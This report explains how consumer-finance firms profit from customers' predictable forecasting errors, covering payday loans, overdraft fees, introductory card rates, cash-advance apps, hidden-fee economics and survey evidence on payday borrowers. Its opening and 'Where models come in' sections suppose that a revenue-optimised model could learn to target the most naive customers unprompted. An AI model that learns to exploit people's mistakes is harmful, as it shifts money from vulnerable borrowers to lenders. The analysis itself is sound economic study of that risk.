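# How AI systems can profit from customers' predictable mistakes in consumer finance

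## What does it mean to profit from a customer's mistake?

Consumer finance is the business of lending to households and running their everyday accounts. Part of its income comes from add-on fees, which customers owe only if they later do something such as paying late or overdrawing an account. People misjudge how often they will do these things, and they tend to err in the same direction, so a firm can profit from their mistakes even if nobody there intends to. Economists have studied this problem for decades. A newer worry is that a lender that trains a statistical model to raise revenue may end up singling out the customers who misjudge most, even though nobody asked the model to do so.

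Suppose a borrower needs $375 and goes to a payday lender, which makes small loans due in full on the next payday. She expects to repay the loan in two weeks and pay one fee, but she takes five months to get out of debt. Her case is close to the average one. According to *Nationwide Pew Survey Challenges Conventional Wisdom on Payday Loans* (2012), from the US research charity Pew Charitable Trusts, the average borrower pays $520 in interest for eight loans or extensions of $375, or $65 for each. That borrower spends five months of the year in debt, though not necessarily in one stretch.

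So she planned to pay $65 and paid $520. The other $455 went to the lender, which has to cover staff, funding and bad loans out of its fees. But the lender would have received none of that $455 if she had repaid on the first due date. Her bank may have earned money too, because banks can charge a penalty when a lender tries to collect from an account that is short of money. Half of online payday borrowers had at least one such attempt over 18 months, and those borrowers paid their banks an average of $185 in penalties, according to *Payday Loans, Auto Title Loans, and High-Cost Installment Loans* (2016), a factsheet from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for these products.

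### Kinds of mistake

A customer's forecasting error is the gap between what she expects to borrow or pay and what she actually borrows or pays. Here it is $455, or a little over four months. A naive customer does not foresee the fee, or does not foresee her own later behaviour. A sophisticated customer foresees them and plans around them, perhaps by borrowing less or by choosing a loan with instalments. These terms do not describe intelligence, and the same person can be sophisticated about her credit card and naive about her overdraft.

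One source of error is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to today's costs and benefits, which leads people to abandon their earlier plans. Suppose a borrower values every future dollar at 70 cents today. She owes $100 and can either repay it on payday or wait two weeks and repay $115. A month ahead, both payments are in the future, so she compares $70 with $80.50 and plans to repay on payday. When payday comes, the $100 is a present cost and feels like $100, while the $115 still feels like $80.50, so she delays. If she is naive, she believes she will delay only once, but two weeks later she makes the same choice again. A sophisticated borrower with the same impatience might foresee ten delays and a total repayment of $250. Even at 70 cents on the dollar, that feels like $175, so she repays now.

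Kuchler and Pagel (2019), in *Sticking to Your Plan*, measured this kind of shortfall among 516 users of ReadyForZero, a US online service for people paying off debt. Each user had set a monthly repayment target, but for every dollar of planned repayment, the average user cut their debt by only 25 to 30 cents. They inferred impatience from how much a user's spending on things like restaurant meals jumped after payday, and awareness of that impatience from whether the jump shrank when the user had more money available. They classed about half the users as sophisticated, meaning aware of their impatience, and those users' plans predicted their repayments better. All the users had sought help with debt, so the size of the shortfall may not carry over to cardholders in general.

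Over-optimism is a mistake about circumstances. If a borrower has the same chance of being able to repay on every payday, the number of fees she should expect is one divided by that chance. If each fee is $65 and she puts her chance at 90 percent, she expects to pay about $72 in total. If the true figure is 30 percent, she should expect about $217, so she underestimates her fees by about $145 even if she is perfectly patient.

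Inattention means overlooking a charge or a rule altogether. Many store cards offer "deferred interest". The customer pays no interest if she pays off the whole purchase within a set period, such as twelve months, but if any balance remains, the issuer usually charges all the interest accrued since the purchase. A customer who buys an $800 appliance on a twelve-month offer and pays $62.50 a month still owes $50 at the end. At 31 percent, roughly the average store-card rate in CFPB's *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025), she then also owes about $140 in back interest. Issuers charged over $3.8 billion in deferred interest in 2024. Economists use the term "shrouded attribute" for a price or feature that the seller makes easy to overlook.

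### How four products earn money

A payday lender charges a flat fee per loan. The median storefront loan in the CFPB factsheet is $350 for 14 days at $15 per $100, so the fee is $52.50, an annual percentage rate (APR) of 391 percent. Repaying in one go takes about a third of a typical borrower's paycheck, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Payday Loans Cost 4 Times More in States With Few Consumer Protections* (2022), and many borrowers who manage it have to borrow again straight away. Each renewal adds another full fee and pays off none of the original sum. The CFPB calculates that the fees exceed the amount borrowed after the first loan and six renewals.

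A bank charges an overdraft fee when it lets a payment through that the account does not have enough money to cover. The fee is usually a flat amount, so a $12 purchase might incur the same $35 fee as a $200 shortfall. To avoid the fee, a customer has to know what the balance will be on the day each payment clears, which depends on when wages arrive and when other bills go out.

A credit card with a low introductory rate charges little or no interest at first, almost always zero percent for six to 21 months, and then applies the ordinary rate to any remaining balance. The ordinary rate averaged 27.5 percent on new general-purpose accounts in 2024. The issuer also collects late fees, and a share of each purchase from the shop. The CFPB found that 79 percent of accounts whose offer ended in 2024 still had a balance afterwards, though a balance on a statement does not necessarily mean that the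 customer will pay interest on it. Among introductory-rate cards opened between 2015 and 2021, 45 percent carried debt over in the month after the offer ended, compared with 42 percent of accounts in an average month. The gap in interest was wider. Customers with prime (middling to good) credit scores paid $662 in interest over three years on introductory-rate cards and $451 on others.

Cash-advance apps pay out part of the next wage early. The advance is nominally free, but users can pay for a faster transfer, and some apps add a membership fee or ask for a "tip". CFPB's *Data Spotlight* covers eight providers that work through employers. Faster transfers accounted for about 97 percent of the fees workers paid in 2021 and 2022. The average fee was $3.18, and the average worker took 27 advances a year. Apps that deal directly with the public tend to cost more. Rogelberg (2026), in *10 million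 Americans are using advance loan apps to get their paychecks*, reports on an analysis of 10,000 consumers' bank transactions by the Center for Responsible Lending, a group that campaigns against high-cost credit. It found that 96 percent of advances from these apps carried a fee or tip, that these charges cost users about $208 a year, and that the average advance had an APR of 232 percent.

How much these apps cost a customer depends mostly on how often the customer borrows. A typical advance from one of them, MoneyLion, is $50 for ten days and costs $6.99, including a $2 tip, according to figures from a New York Attorney General's lawsuit collected in the Center for Responsible Lending's *Payday Loan Apps* (2026). Borrowers take about two advances a week. At that pace, a customer who thinks only of the $7 charge for each advance spends around $720 a year.

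### Where models come in

A model's objective is the quantity its builders train or tune it to maximize or minimize. For a default model, which predicts whether a borrower will fail to repay, that quantity is usually prediction error. A profit model predicts how much a customer will earn the lender, counting interest, fees and losses, and the lender can use it to choose the customers or terms with the highest expected profit.

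A model that predicts default and a model that predicts profit can rank the same people in opposite order. Suppose two people apply for a $375 payday loan. The first will pay a single $65 fee and has a 5 percent chance of never repaying the $375. The second will pay $520 in fees and has a 20 percent chance. The default model favours the first applicant. Before running costs, the lender can expect to earn about $46 on the first ($65 less 5 percent of $375) and $445 on the second, so the profit model favours the second by nearly ten to one. This calculation doesn't take into account whether the second applicant expected to pay that much. The same pattern is milder in credit cards, where customers who pay in full each month bring the issuer no interest, and the issuer makes its money from those who carry a balance and do not default.

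Such predictions matter in pricing. According to the CFPB, the factors an issuer may consider when setting a card's margin include credit risk, profit targets, borrowers' sensitivity to price and reliance on other fees. Issuers typically set a range of margins for each card product, then place each approved customer within that range based on creditworthiness.

US law restricts raising the interest rate on an existing balance, but a card issuer can raise the credit limit without a request from the customer, provided it considers the customer's ability to pay. Most increases happen this way. Large issuers have given these increases more often to customers with middling credit scores than to those with the highest or lowest. The CFPB describes this as risk management, in which issuers start with a low limit, watch how the customer repays, and then lend more. A profit objective might produce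 much the same pattern, since customers with the best scores repay roughly their whole balance every month and so pay little interest. The published totals are consistent with both explanations.

Firms use marketing models to choose who receives an offer, and recommenders to choose which product or message each user sees, for instance on the home screen of a banking app. A recommender may maximize clicks, completed applications or revenue. Firms also tune screens with A/B tests, which show users different versions at random, and keep the version that scores best. A cash-advance app could test a tip box that starts at $2 against one that starts at zero. If the score is revenue, the $2 box will probably win, but the firm will not learn from the test whether users chose to tip or failed to notice the tip.

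### The test for exploitation

This report defines exploitation as the profit a firm would lose if the customer had forecast correctly. Let P be what the firm actually earns from a customer, and P* what it would have earned if she had faced the same offers at the same prices but known the true odds of what she would later borrow and pay. Exploitation is P − P*. Learned exploitation is the part that arises because somebody optimised a model for revenue or clicks, without anyone designing it in.

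Pew Charitable Trusts found that lenders in Idaho charged 25 percent per pay period on a $500 single-payment loan, so borrowing for two weeks cost $125 and reborrowing for four months cost $1,000. A comparable four-month instalment loan from the same group of lenders cost $532. A borrower who expects to owe for two weeks compares $125 with $532 and takes the single-payment loan. If she then owes for four months, the amount of exploitation depends on what she would have done with a correct forecast. If she would have taken the instalment loan, $468 of the $1,000 is exploitation, ignoring any difference in the lenders' costs. If she would not have borrowed at all, the exploitation is the lender's entire profit on the loan. If she would have made the same choice, it is zero, regardless of how high the price was.

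That last possibility keeps ordinary risk pricing out of the definition. About one payday borrower in five eventually defaults, and someone has to cover the losses. In 2024, credit cards tied to the prime rate, a benchmark for bank lending, charged an average of 20.3 percentage points above it to customers with subprime scores or worse and 13.7 to those with the best scores. A low-scoring customer who foresaw every payment would still face the higher rate, because her forecast does not change the lender's expected losses. The definition also excludes a price that is high only because customers have nowhere else to go, since that price may be a bad bargain but does not depend on a mistake.

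Discrimination is a separate wrong from profiting from mistakes. A lender that charges women $20 more than men of equal risk discriminates even if the women all expect the extra charge, and a lender can exploit mistakes that are spread evenly across the population. In practice the two may overlap. Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (*Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, 2023) define algorithmic harm as the exploitation of missing information or behavioural biases, and warn that it can fall disproportionately on women and people of color. They focus on the harm to the customer, who may buy something of little value to her or overpay for something useful. The test here uses the firm's profit instead, because it is easier to connect to a model's objective.

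Fraud is harder to distinguish from exploitation by this test alone, since a lender that lies about its fees also loses the profit once the customer knows the truth. The difference is that fraud requires deception, while the payday borrower can be exploited under a contract that accurately states the fee, the due date and the APR. She can read all of it and still misjudge her own behavior.

The test also excludes some profits that many people would object to. A sophisticated borrower with strong present bias may foresee the five months, dislike the prospect and borrow anyway. She has made no forecasting error, so the lender's profit from her does not count as profit from a mistake, even if she would welcome a law that stopped her.

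### Why the test is hard to apply

A lender's records show what a customer did and paid but seldom what she expected, and an expensive choice may be deliberate. Pew Charitable Trusts (2013) found that payday borrowers largely saw a choice between a lump sum they could not afford and a repeated fee they could. A borrower facing that choice may have decided that keeping her rent up to date was worth paying $520, and her account history would be identical to the naive borrower's. Card users may also run up a balance at zero percent on purpose, and the CFPB cautions that people who choose introductory offers may already have different borrowing habits.

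Figures on repeat borrowing don't show whether borrowers made a mistake, because they don't measure what borrowers expected when they took out the loan. They are also easy to misread. CFPB's *Data Point* (2014) reports that borrowers roll over more than 80 percent of payday loans or follow them with another within 14 days. American Banker's *Payday Lending Report Has Takeaways For Both Sides* reports, from the same research, that borrowers renew about 55 percent of new loans once or never. Both can be true because the first figure counts every loan, and long runs of borrowing contain more loans. For example, if one person borrows once and another borrows nine times in a row, half the borrowers never renew, but eight of the ten loans lead to another.

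Kuchler and Pagel could identify a shortfall only because ReadyForZero had asked its users for a plan at the start. They point out that without the plan, they could not have ruled out that slow repayment was the best choice for reasons the data don't show. A few researchers have since asked payday borrowers directly how long they expect to owe. But one customer's wrong forecast doesn't prove she made a mistake, since she may have judged the odds correctly and then lost her job. Mistakes show up reliably only as an average gap between forecasts and outcomes across many people.

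P* is a guess too, because nobody observes the loan that a better-informed customer would have taken. It also assumes that prices stay the same, which is reasonable for one customer among thousands. But if every customer forecast correctly, firms would lose the fees that help pay for zero-percent offers and free accounts, and would have to charge for those openly. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson modeled such a market, in which customers who avoid the fees benefit because others pay them.

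## Why does competition not remove hidden fees?

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) showed that hidden fees can survive even with many competing firms and free advertising. This is an exception to an argument that the economist Carl Shapiro made in 1995 about manufacturers that sell equipment cheaply and then overcharge for parts and supplies. Applied to banks, the argument is that if they earn a lot from fees that customers don't foresee, an honest rival should be able to point this out, charge a fair price and take the customers.

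Gabaix and Laibson's explanation depends on some customers not thinking about the fee at all. If every customer thought about the fee, they would all assume that a hidden price was a high one, and firms would do better to publish it. Gabaix and Laibson cite a UK Treasury survey from 2000 in which about half the respondents said they did not know what their own bank charged for common services.

### The model

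A bank offers an account at some price, which can be negative if the bank pays a joining bonus. It also sets an add-on fee, up to a ceiling C. The law might set this ceiling, or it might be the point at which customers complain or close their accounts. A customer who thinks ahead can avoid the fee by, for example, keeping spare money in the account, which costs her the equivalent of E dollars in effort. A share N of customers is naive.

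Each bank first sets its two prices and decides whether to hide the fee or advertise it. Customers then choose a bank. Sophisticated customers take the fee into account even when they can't see it, because they expect a bank that hides its fee to charge the maximum. Naive customers compare only the account prices. If any bank advertises the fee, some naive customers notice and then behave like sophisticated customers at every bank. Finally, the fee falls due, and everyone who has not made the effort to avoid it pays.

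Banks hide the fee if N is greater than E/C. They then charge the full C, and competition pushes them to pay out the expected fee income, N × C per customer, as a bonus. If N is below E/C, they show the fee and lower it to E, the most a sophisticated customer will pay rather than avoid it.

Suppose that accounts cost nothing to run, fees can reach $200 a year, avoiding them takes effort worth $40, and half the customers are naive. Banks hide the fee because the naive share is above the threshold of 40/200, or 20 percent. Only the naive half pay the $200, which comes to $100 per customer on average, and competition leads banks to return this to every customer as a $100 joining bonus. A naive customer gets the bonus, pays $200 in fees and ends up $100 worse off, while a sophisticated customer gets the bonus, avoids the fees with $40 of effort and ends up $60 better off.

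The bank breaks even, but it still exploits its naive customers in the sense defined earlier. It earns $100 from each after the bonus and would lose $100 on each if they foresaw the fee, so exploitation is $200 per naive customer. A bank's overall profit is therefore a poor measure of how much it depends on customers' mistakes. In the model, weaker competition shrinks the bonus and raises the bank's profit, but hiding the fee does not change the industry's total profit.

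Changing the naive share in the same illustration gives these results:

| Naive share | Fee | Joining bonus | Naive customer's net result | Sophisticated customer's net result | Wasted effort per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $200, hidden | $160 | −$40 | +$120 | $8 |
| 50% | $200, hidden | $100 | −$100 | +$60 | $20 |
| 30% | $200, hidden | $60 | −$140 | +$20 | $28 |
| 10% | $40, shown | $40 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

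The hidden fee is a transfer from naive customers to the bank, which passes it on to all customers as a bonus. The waste is the effort sophisticated customers spend avoiding a charge for something that costs the bank nothing to provide. Waste therefore grows as customers become better informed, until the naive share drops below 20 percent and the hidden fee disappears. Until then, those who stay naive also lose more, because the bonus shrinks as fewer people pay the fee.

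### The curse of debiasing

Suppose a transparent bank enters the market with no bonus and no fees, and explains to a naive customer what her current bank is charging her. She stays with her current bank because she can keep its $100 bonus and avoid the fee with effort equivalent to $40, which leaves her $60 ahead, while switching would gain her nothing. The transparent bank would have to pay her more than $60 to win her, and it has no fee income to fund that payment.

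Her old bank also loses when she learns about the fee, since it used to make $100 on her and now loses $100. Neither bank has a reason to tell her, because a customer who knows about the fee is less profitable to any bank, including the one that taught her. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing." The old bank can't easily get rid of its sophisticated customers either. They look like everyone else when they open an account, and a smaller bonus would drive away the naive customers too. A bank that could tell the two groups apart would not have this problem, which is one reason personalized offers matter.

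Gabaix and Laibson give a credit-card example from the mid-2000s. Chase offered zero percent on balances transferred from other cards, but its small print let it apply customers' payments to those balances first, while new purchases built up interest at the ordinary rate. Naive customers who also shopped with the card paid for the offer, which sophisticated customers could use without ever buying anything with the card. US law has since restricted this way of allocating payments.

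Even above the threshold, the market can sometimes settle on open fees. For example, if half the customers are naive and an advertisement would reach more than 60 percent of them, fewer than 20 percent of all customers would remain naive. Either hidden or open fees are then possible, and the model does not predict which. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026) mentions another complication from later research by Johnen (2020): firms can sometimes profit from educating customers, but they may do it to soften competition and charge the remaining naive customers more.

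Firms have other reasons not to tell customers about hidden fees. In practice, advertising costs money. Customers who hear a bank talk about fees may think only of that bank's fees. And some customers would not buy the product if they knew its full cost, so a firm that explains the cost shrinks its own market. This seems particularly relevant to payday loans, where the alternative may be not to borrow.

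### Fee limits, reputation and learning

The outcome in this illustration depends on the fee ceiling. With half the customers naive and $40 of avoidance effort, hiding the fee stops working once the ceiling falls below $80. Banks then show a $40 fee and pay a $40 bonus, so every customer breaks even. With a ceiling of $100, naive customers lose $50 instead of $100, but sophisticated customers still each put in $40 of effort to avoid the fee, so the waste doesn't change. If the ceiling is below $40, avoiding the fee isn't worth the effort for anyone. Banks hide the fee again, but every customer pays it and gets the same amount back as a bonus.

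Gabaix and Laibson warn that capping fees often does more harm than good. A regulator would need to know how many customers are naive and how hard the fee is to avoid, and both are hard to observe. A cap would also reduce the subsidy that sophisticated customers now receive.

Reputation could help limit fees, as a cap would. If a $200 fee makes customers angry enough to leave or warn their friends, the most a bank can practically charge is less than $200. Ayres and Nalebuff (2003), whom Gabaix and Laibson cite, argue that firms with high add-on prices are partly shortsighted and would earn more by building a reputation for low ones. But a reputation for low fees attracts only people who think about fees, and in the model those people prefer the bank with the bonus. Reputation can protect naive customers only if they react after paying the fee or care about fair treatment for its own sake.

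Learning is a more serious challenge to the model, since someone who has paid a fee several times should start to expect it. Gabaix and Laibson extend the model to include learning. Suppose customers keep an account for four years, with a possible $200 fee each year, and naive customers learn to expect the fee after two. Hidden fees now last only if at least 40 percent of new customers are naive, up from 20 percent without learning. If half are naive, banks still hide the fee and pay a $200 bonus. Over the four years, naive customers end up $280 behind and sophisticated customers $40 ahead. If naive customers learned after one year, the required share would be 80 percent, and a transparent bank could win customers by educating them.

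There is some evidence that bank customers learn to avoid these fees. Agarwal and colleagues (2005), also cited by Gabaix and Laibson, found that customers pay fewer add-on fees the longer they have been with a bank. This helps distinguish mistakes from ordinary demand. A customer who has just paid a fee should be more likely than others to pay again if she values the service, but less likely if she overlooked the fee.

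Hidden fees can persist even when customers learn about them, because new naive customers keep arriving, people forget (especially when the fee is small), and firms invent new fees. Gabaix and Laibson suggest that each fee starts out hidden and expensive, then becomes better known and cheaper while the firm shifts its focus to a newer one.

### Contracts built around a wrong forecast

Even a borrower who knows every fee in her contract can be wrong about what she will do. Gabaix and Laibson note that their results also hold if customers know about the add-on but underestimate how much they will use it, as optimistic credit-card users might. Other economists have asked how a firm would design the whole contract around such a customer.

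Competition does not remove hidden fees partly because a firm does best by charging more than cost for whatever customers will use more than they expect, and making the rest of the deal look cheap. Credit card customers get the benefit now and repay later, so a naive customer tends to borrow more than she planned. The card issuer therefore does better with high interest and late fees, paired with a generous introductory offer. Exercise takes effort now and brings the benefit later, so a naive customer tends to exercise less than she planned, and a gym does better with a flat monthly fee and free visits. Balzer and Young cite health-club members who paid over $17 a visit on a monthly contract when they could have bought $10 passes, and who missed out on average savings of $600. In both cases the firm also gains from automatic renewal and delayed charges, because customers underestimate how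 long they will put off leaving.

A firm can exploit naive customers without knowing who they are if it can get customers to sort themselves. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, study a seller whose customers' tastes will change after they sign, and who differ only in how well they foresee this. The seller offers a menu of contracts from which relatively sophisticated customers choose one that ties them to their original plan, while relatively naive customers choose one that amounts to a bet on their own future behavior. Eliaz and Spiegler find that the seller exploits more naive customers more heavily and makes more profit from them.

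Competition between lenders changes who gets the money, but it doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. Suppose a borrower values each later dollar at 70 cents when a payment falls due. Interest rates are zero and lenders break even. Repaying x hundred dollars in a month hurts her as much as losing x²/2 hundred dollars of spending, so each extra dollar she repays that month hurts more than the last. If she is sophisticated, the best loan for her is $200, repaid in two fixed payments of $100.

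If she is naive, a lender can offer her a loan that looks much better. It lends her $243 and lets her repay either about $156 next month, or $100 next month and $143 the month after. She expects to make the single payment, and so to repay about $87 less than she borrowed. When the bill comes, the $143 is still a month away and feels like $100, and the lender has set the terms so that she now chooses the slower option. She repays the full $243, and the lender breaks even.

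She has not lost any money to the lender, but she has borrowed $43 more than the sophisticated borrower and suffers about $52 more from repaying it, so the mistake leaves her worse off by the equivalent of $9. An honest lender can't win her over with the $200 loan, because she compares it with a $243 loan that she expects to repay for $156.

She only has to overestimate her patience slightly to end up with the same contract, because a lender that knows how impatient she is can price the delay just low enough to tempt her. This is possible because her cost jumps if she fails to keep to the plan. Deferred-interest store cards have the same feature, since even a small unpaid balance triggers all the back interest. If lenders had to let borrowers postpone small amounts for proportionately small charges, a slightly naive borrower would lose only a little money. Lenders would probably also lend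 less, but in this example borrowing less would be good for her.

### When customers choose how much to think

In most of these models, the share of naive customers is fixed. But people are more likely to read the terms, ask for advice or think about their own habits when a mistake would be expensive. Balzer and Young include this in a model where a single firm offers its contracts and each customer then decides whether to work out how she will really behave. Working this out takes time, effort or money for advice, and the burden varies from person to person. She does it if the burden is smaller than what she would lose by staying naive.

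They call that loss the depth of exploitation, and they call the share of customers who stay naive its reach. Depth differs from exploitation as defined earlier, which measures the firm's profit. The firm chooses the depth that maximizes reach times the extra profit from each naive customer. That extra profit is the depth minus any value the firm destroys by steering the customer into an unsuitable deal.

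For example, suppose customers think an offer through only if they would otherwise lose more than a certain amount, and that amount is spread evenly across customers from $0 to $200. Suppose also that the firm keeps every dollar a naive customer loses. If each naive customer loses $150, three quarters of customers think the offer through, and the firm earns $150 from each of the rest, or $37.50 per customer overall. If the loss is $100, half stay naive and the firm earns $50 per customer, the most it can get. If the naive share were fixed, the firm would raise the loss to $200.

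Customers who might start thinking therefore partly protect those who never will. But a firm that isn't exploiting anyone has nothing to lose from starting, because the first few dollars of exploitation prompt hardly anyone to think. Balzer and Young prove that if exploitation is profitable when the share of naive customers is fixed, some of it survives when customers can respond.

Competition can lead firms to exploit customers more deeply than a monopolist would. A monopolist serves the whole market, so it loses profit when deeper exploitation makes customers wise up. A competing firm has to make its contract look as attractive as possible to naive customers. If it offers a less exploitative contract that still breaks even, the contract looks worse to them and they go elsewhere. The depth of exploitation under competition therefore doesn't depend on how hard customers find it to think.

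Competing firms also pass their profits on to customers. In this model, competition always leaves customers better off if the share who are naive is fixed. If customers can choose how much to think, it can leave them worse off, because the extra effort of protecting themselves may outweigh the better prices. Balzer and Young think this is more likely for temptations such as gambling than for goods such as fitness that people consume too little of. Whenever competition leaves customers worse off, the naive share cannot rise and will usually fall. When it does, more customers are avoiding the trap because getting caught has become more expensive, but a regulator might conclude that competition had educated them.

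Education can backfire for a related reason. In one of Balzer and Young's numerical examples, a program makes thinking easier only for people who already find it fairly easy. If the highest cost of thinking is $200, their formulas give a depth of about $79 before the program, when 70 percent of customers are naive. Afterwards only half are naive, but they are the ones who find thinking hardest and are least likely to react, so the firm raises the depth to $100. The average customer's loss, including the effort of thinking, rises from about $72 to $75.

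A program that gives the most help to the people who find thinking hardest has the opposite effect. In another of the paper's examples, on the same scale, the depth falls from $100 to about $81 and the average loss from $75 to about $61. The share of sophisticated customers also falls, from 50 to 49 percent, because fewer people need to protect themselves. Choosing between the two programs by the number of sophisticated customers would therefore lead to the wrong choice.

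Disclosures and cooling-off periods can rescue people who made no effort to avoid a mistake, which gives customers less reason to make that effort. Balzer and Young call this "cognitive moral hazard", and the firm may respond by exploiting customers more deeply. In their example, customers lose more as the policy gets stronger, until it rescues about 53 percent of those who did not think. By the same formulas, it must rescue about 58 percent before customers are better off than with no policy. The example shows that a weak disclosure can do harm, but experiments are needed to find out whether real disclosures do. Stronger protection always helps if each further percentage increase in the depth of exploitation adds proportionately less to the firm's profit from a naive customer.

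The last policy is a nudge, such as a reminder or default that helps people stick to their original plan. Customers who respond take the attractive option that the firm had included only as bait. The firm must now account for the cost of providing that option, which tends to make exploitation less profitable. But each naive customer is also worth less to the firm, so it has less reason to avoid alerting her to her mistake. In one example, the firm at first exploits customers less deeply, but once the nudge works on about 37 percent of them, it jumps back to the depth it would have chosen without a nudge.

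These results show only that such reversals can happen. Balzer and Young don't estimate how often they happen in any real market, and under other assumptions the same policies help. The most awkward assumption is that a customer who can't foresee her own behavior nevertheless knows how much she would gain by thinking about it. Balzer and Young acknowledge this tension and offer two readings. She may know that she is prone to this kind of mistake without knowing what she will get wrong this time. Or the model may be a simplified version of a slower process, in which bigger losses make people more likely to learn from experience or get advice.

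The evidence they cite supports the second reading better than the first. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2022) found in an experiment that people overestimated how much work they would do later, but became less naive after seeing how much they actually did. Enke and colleagues (2023) found that very high stakes made people think harder but improved their decisions only a little. If that is true of borrowers, the risk that customers will recognize their mistakes may restrain lenders less than the model implies.

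The restraint is also weak when each charge is small. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) found that people keep paying for subscriptions they no longer value, and argued that watching for such charges is not worth most customers' time. Watching for the $3 fee for a faster cash advance may not be worth their time either.

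## Do payday borrowers foresee how long they will owe?

Because theory doesn't determine how many payday borrowers are naive, researchers have to ask borrowers for a forecast when they take out a loan and then check what they do. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, did this with a large payday lender in Indiana, where lenders must report every payday loan to a single database.

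Between January and March 2019, recruiters in 41 of the lender's stores approached customers just before or after they took out a loan and asked them to fill in a survey. Customers first estimated their chance of taking another payday loan, from any lender, in the next eight weeks. The average answer was 70 percent. In the comparison group, which was offered no reward for staying out of debt, 74 percent borrowed again.

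The average borrower was therefore almost right, but newcomers underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. These borrowers, about a quarter of the sample, had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months. The other three quarters were right on average.

Borrowers predicted their future borrowing more accurately than experts expected. Before releasing their results, Allcott and colleagues told 103 experts, mostly academic economists, that about 70 percent of borrowers would borrow again, and asked them to guess what chance borrowers had given. The average guess was 40 percent, which would have meant borrowers were off by 30 points, but they were off by 4.

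The 4-point figure may not hold for payday borrowers in general. Of the 13,191 people who borrowed in those stores on survey days, only 1,205 gave usable answers. They had similar incomes, credit scores and loan sizes to the rest, but people who agree to answer questions about their debts may think about them more. The survey also ran for only two weeks in each store, so it was more likely to include someone who borrows every payday than someone who borrows once a year. Newcomers are therefore probably a bigger share of all payday borrowers than of this sample.

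The question also covered only whether people would borrow again, so a borrower who expected one more loan and took four would have counted as correct.

Experienced borrowers forecast better than newcomers because they predicted more borrowing, not because they borrowed less. They may have learned from earlier loans, or people who found the loans a bad deal may have stopped using them. Either way, an accurate forecast today does not rule out an earlier mistake. A borrower might expect to repay her first loan in two weeks, then realize by her fourth loan that she will need a fifth. Allcott and colleagues would count her as experienced and her forecast as accurate. But if she would never have taken the first loan had she known how long she would owe, the lender's entire profit from her is exploitation.

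### What borrowers would pay to stop

Allcott and colleagues also wanted to know whether borrowers were happy with the borrowing they predicted. They offered $100, paid about twelve weeks later, to anyone who took no payday loans for eight weeks. They then had each borrower choose between this reward and various guaranteed sums, to find the sum she valued equally. A small share of participants received one of their choices, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. On average, borrowers valued the reward at $52.

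That is more than the reward should have been worth to a borrower content with her future choices. Borrowers thought the $100 reward would cut their chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 percent. In the 30 percent of cases where she would have stayed out of debt anyway, such a borrower gets the $100 without giving anything up, which is worth $30 on average. In another 20 percent of cases, she gives up a loan to get the money. The value of those loans to her ranges from almost nothing to almost $100, so she gains about $50 on average in these cases, which adds $10 and brings the total to $40.

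The extra $12 is what borrowers would pay for help avoiding loans they expected to take but would rather not. This is probably an underestimate, because the borrowers disliked risk, valuing a coin flip for $100 at only $42. In a separate question, 54 percent said they would "very much" like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, and only 10 percent said they wouldn't like any.

Many of these borrowers seem to be sophisticated in the sense used earlier: they know they have present bias. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the average borrower values a later dollar at 74 to 83 cents when the time comes to repay, and beforehand expects to value it at 76 to 87 cents. The small gap between the two is naivety, which is larger for newcomers and roughly zero for everyone else.

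People made a much bigger error in predicting how they would respond to the reward. Among those offered it, 70 percent borrowed again, compared with the 50 percent they had predicted. Some may have forgotten about it, since people claimed only 44 percent of the $100 gift cards, compared with 76 percent of the $10 cards they got for taking part. Experienced borrowers were no better than newcomers at predicting the reward's effect.

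Allcott and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar reward and exclude it from their measure of naivety. That seems reasonable for an ordinary payday loan, which hardly changes from one payday to the next. It seems less reasonable when a lender keeps testing new offers, because a customer's experience with the old terms may not help her much with the new ones.

### Would a ban help?

Allcott and colleagues put their estimates into a model in which a borrower takes out a loan and, each payday, decides whether to repay, borrow again or default. How hard it is for her to find the money varies from payday to payday. In the main versions of the model, borrowers get 89 to 96 percent as much benefit from payday loans as they would if they had no present bias and forecast perfectly. In the model, a ban therefore makes borrowers worse off on average, even if they can switch from payday loans,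 which charge 15 percent, to loans that charge 25 percent.

Limiting repeat loans does a little better than a ban. In the main versions of the model, requiring borrowers to repay by the third due date leaves them slightly better off, because they repay sooner, as they had wanted to. But in versions where repaying is very easy on some paydays and very hard on others, the limit harms them too. Of the experts, 56 percent thought a ban would help consumers, and 50 percent thought a limit on repeat loans would.

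These losses are milder than in the earlier example of the $243 loan, where a slightly naive borrower ended up with the same bad contract as a very naive one, because that example included no unexpected changes in the borrower's finances. When money is tight on some paydays and not on others, even a patient borrower waits for a good payday to repay, so slight naivety changes only the close decisions.

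The other difference is that the lender in the $243 example designs the loan around the borrower's mistake. Allcott and colleagues keep the price and terms fixed, which suits Indiana, where the main lenders all charge the legal maximum. Their model also leaves out hidden fees, because the lender they study displays its prices. We can therefore learn little from their results about a lender that can adjust its offer to each customer. Allcott and colleagues judge welfare by borrowers' long-run preferences. Some economists dispute that standard, but a different one would probably make regulation look worse.

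### The borrowers who stay longest

An earlier survey came closer to asking how long people expect to owe. *Assessing the Optimism of Payday Loan Borrowers* (Ronald Mann, 2013) asked customers of one payday lender in five states when they would next go a whole pay period without borrowing, and compared their answers with what happened. About 60 percent predicted accurately. Mann concluded that the evidence contradicts the common view that nearly all long borrowing happens because lenders mislead people or people fool themselves.

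Both surveys suggest that most borrowers have a fair idea of how long they will owe. In the Indiana survey, the people who had borrowed least so far were the ones who got it wrong. In Mann's data, it was the people who ended up borrowing for longest. None of those who borrowed for more than 200 days had given a number when asked, according to the CFPB's *Payday, Vehicle Title, and Certain High-Cost Installment Loans* (2020).

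The samples may explain part of the difference. Mann surveyed only people who had not borrowed in the previous 30 days, whereas the Indiana survey included people who borrowed every payday. Both findings could be true of the same people if newcomers who underestimate their borrowing go on to borrow for a long time.

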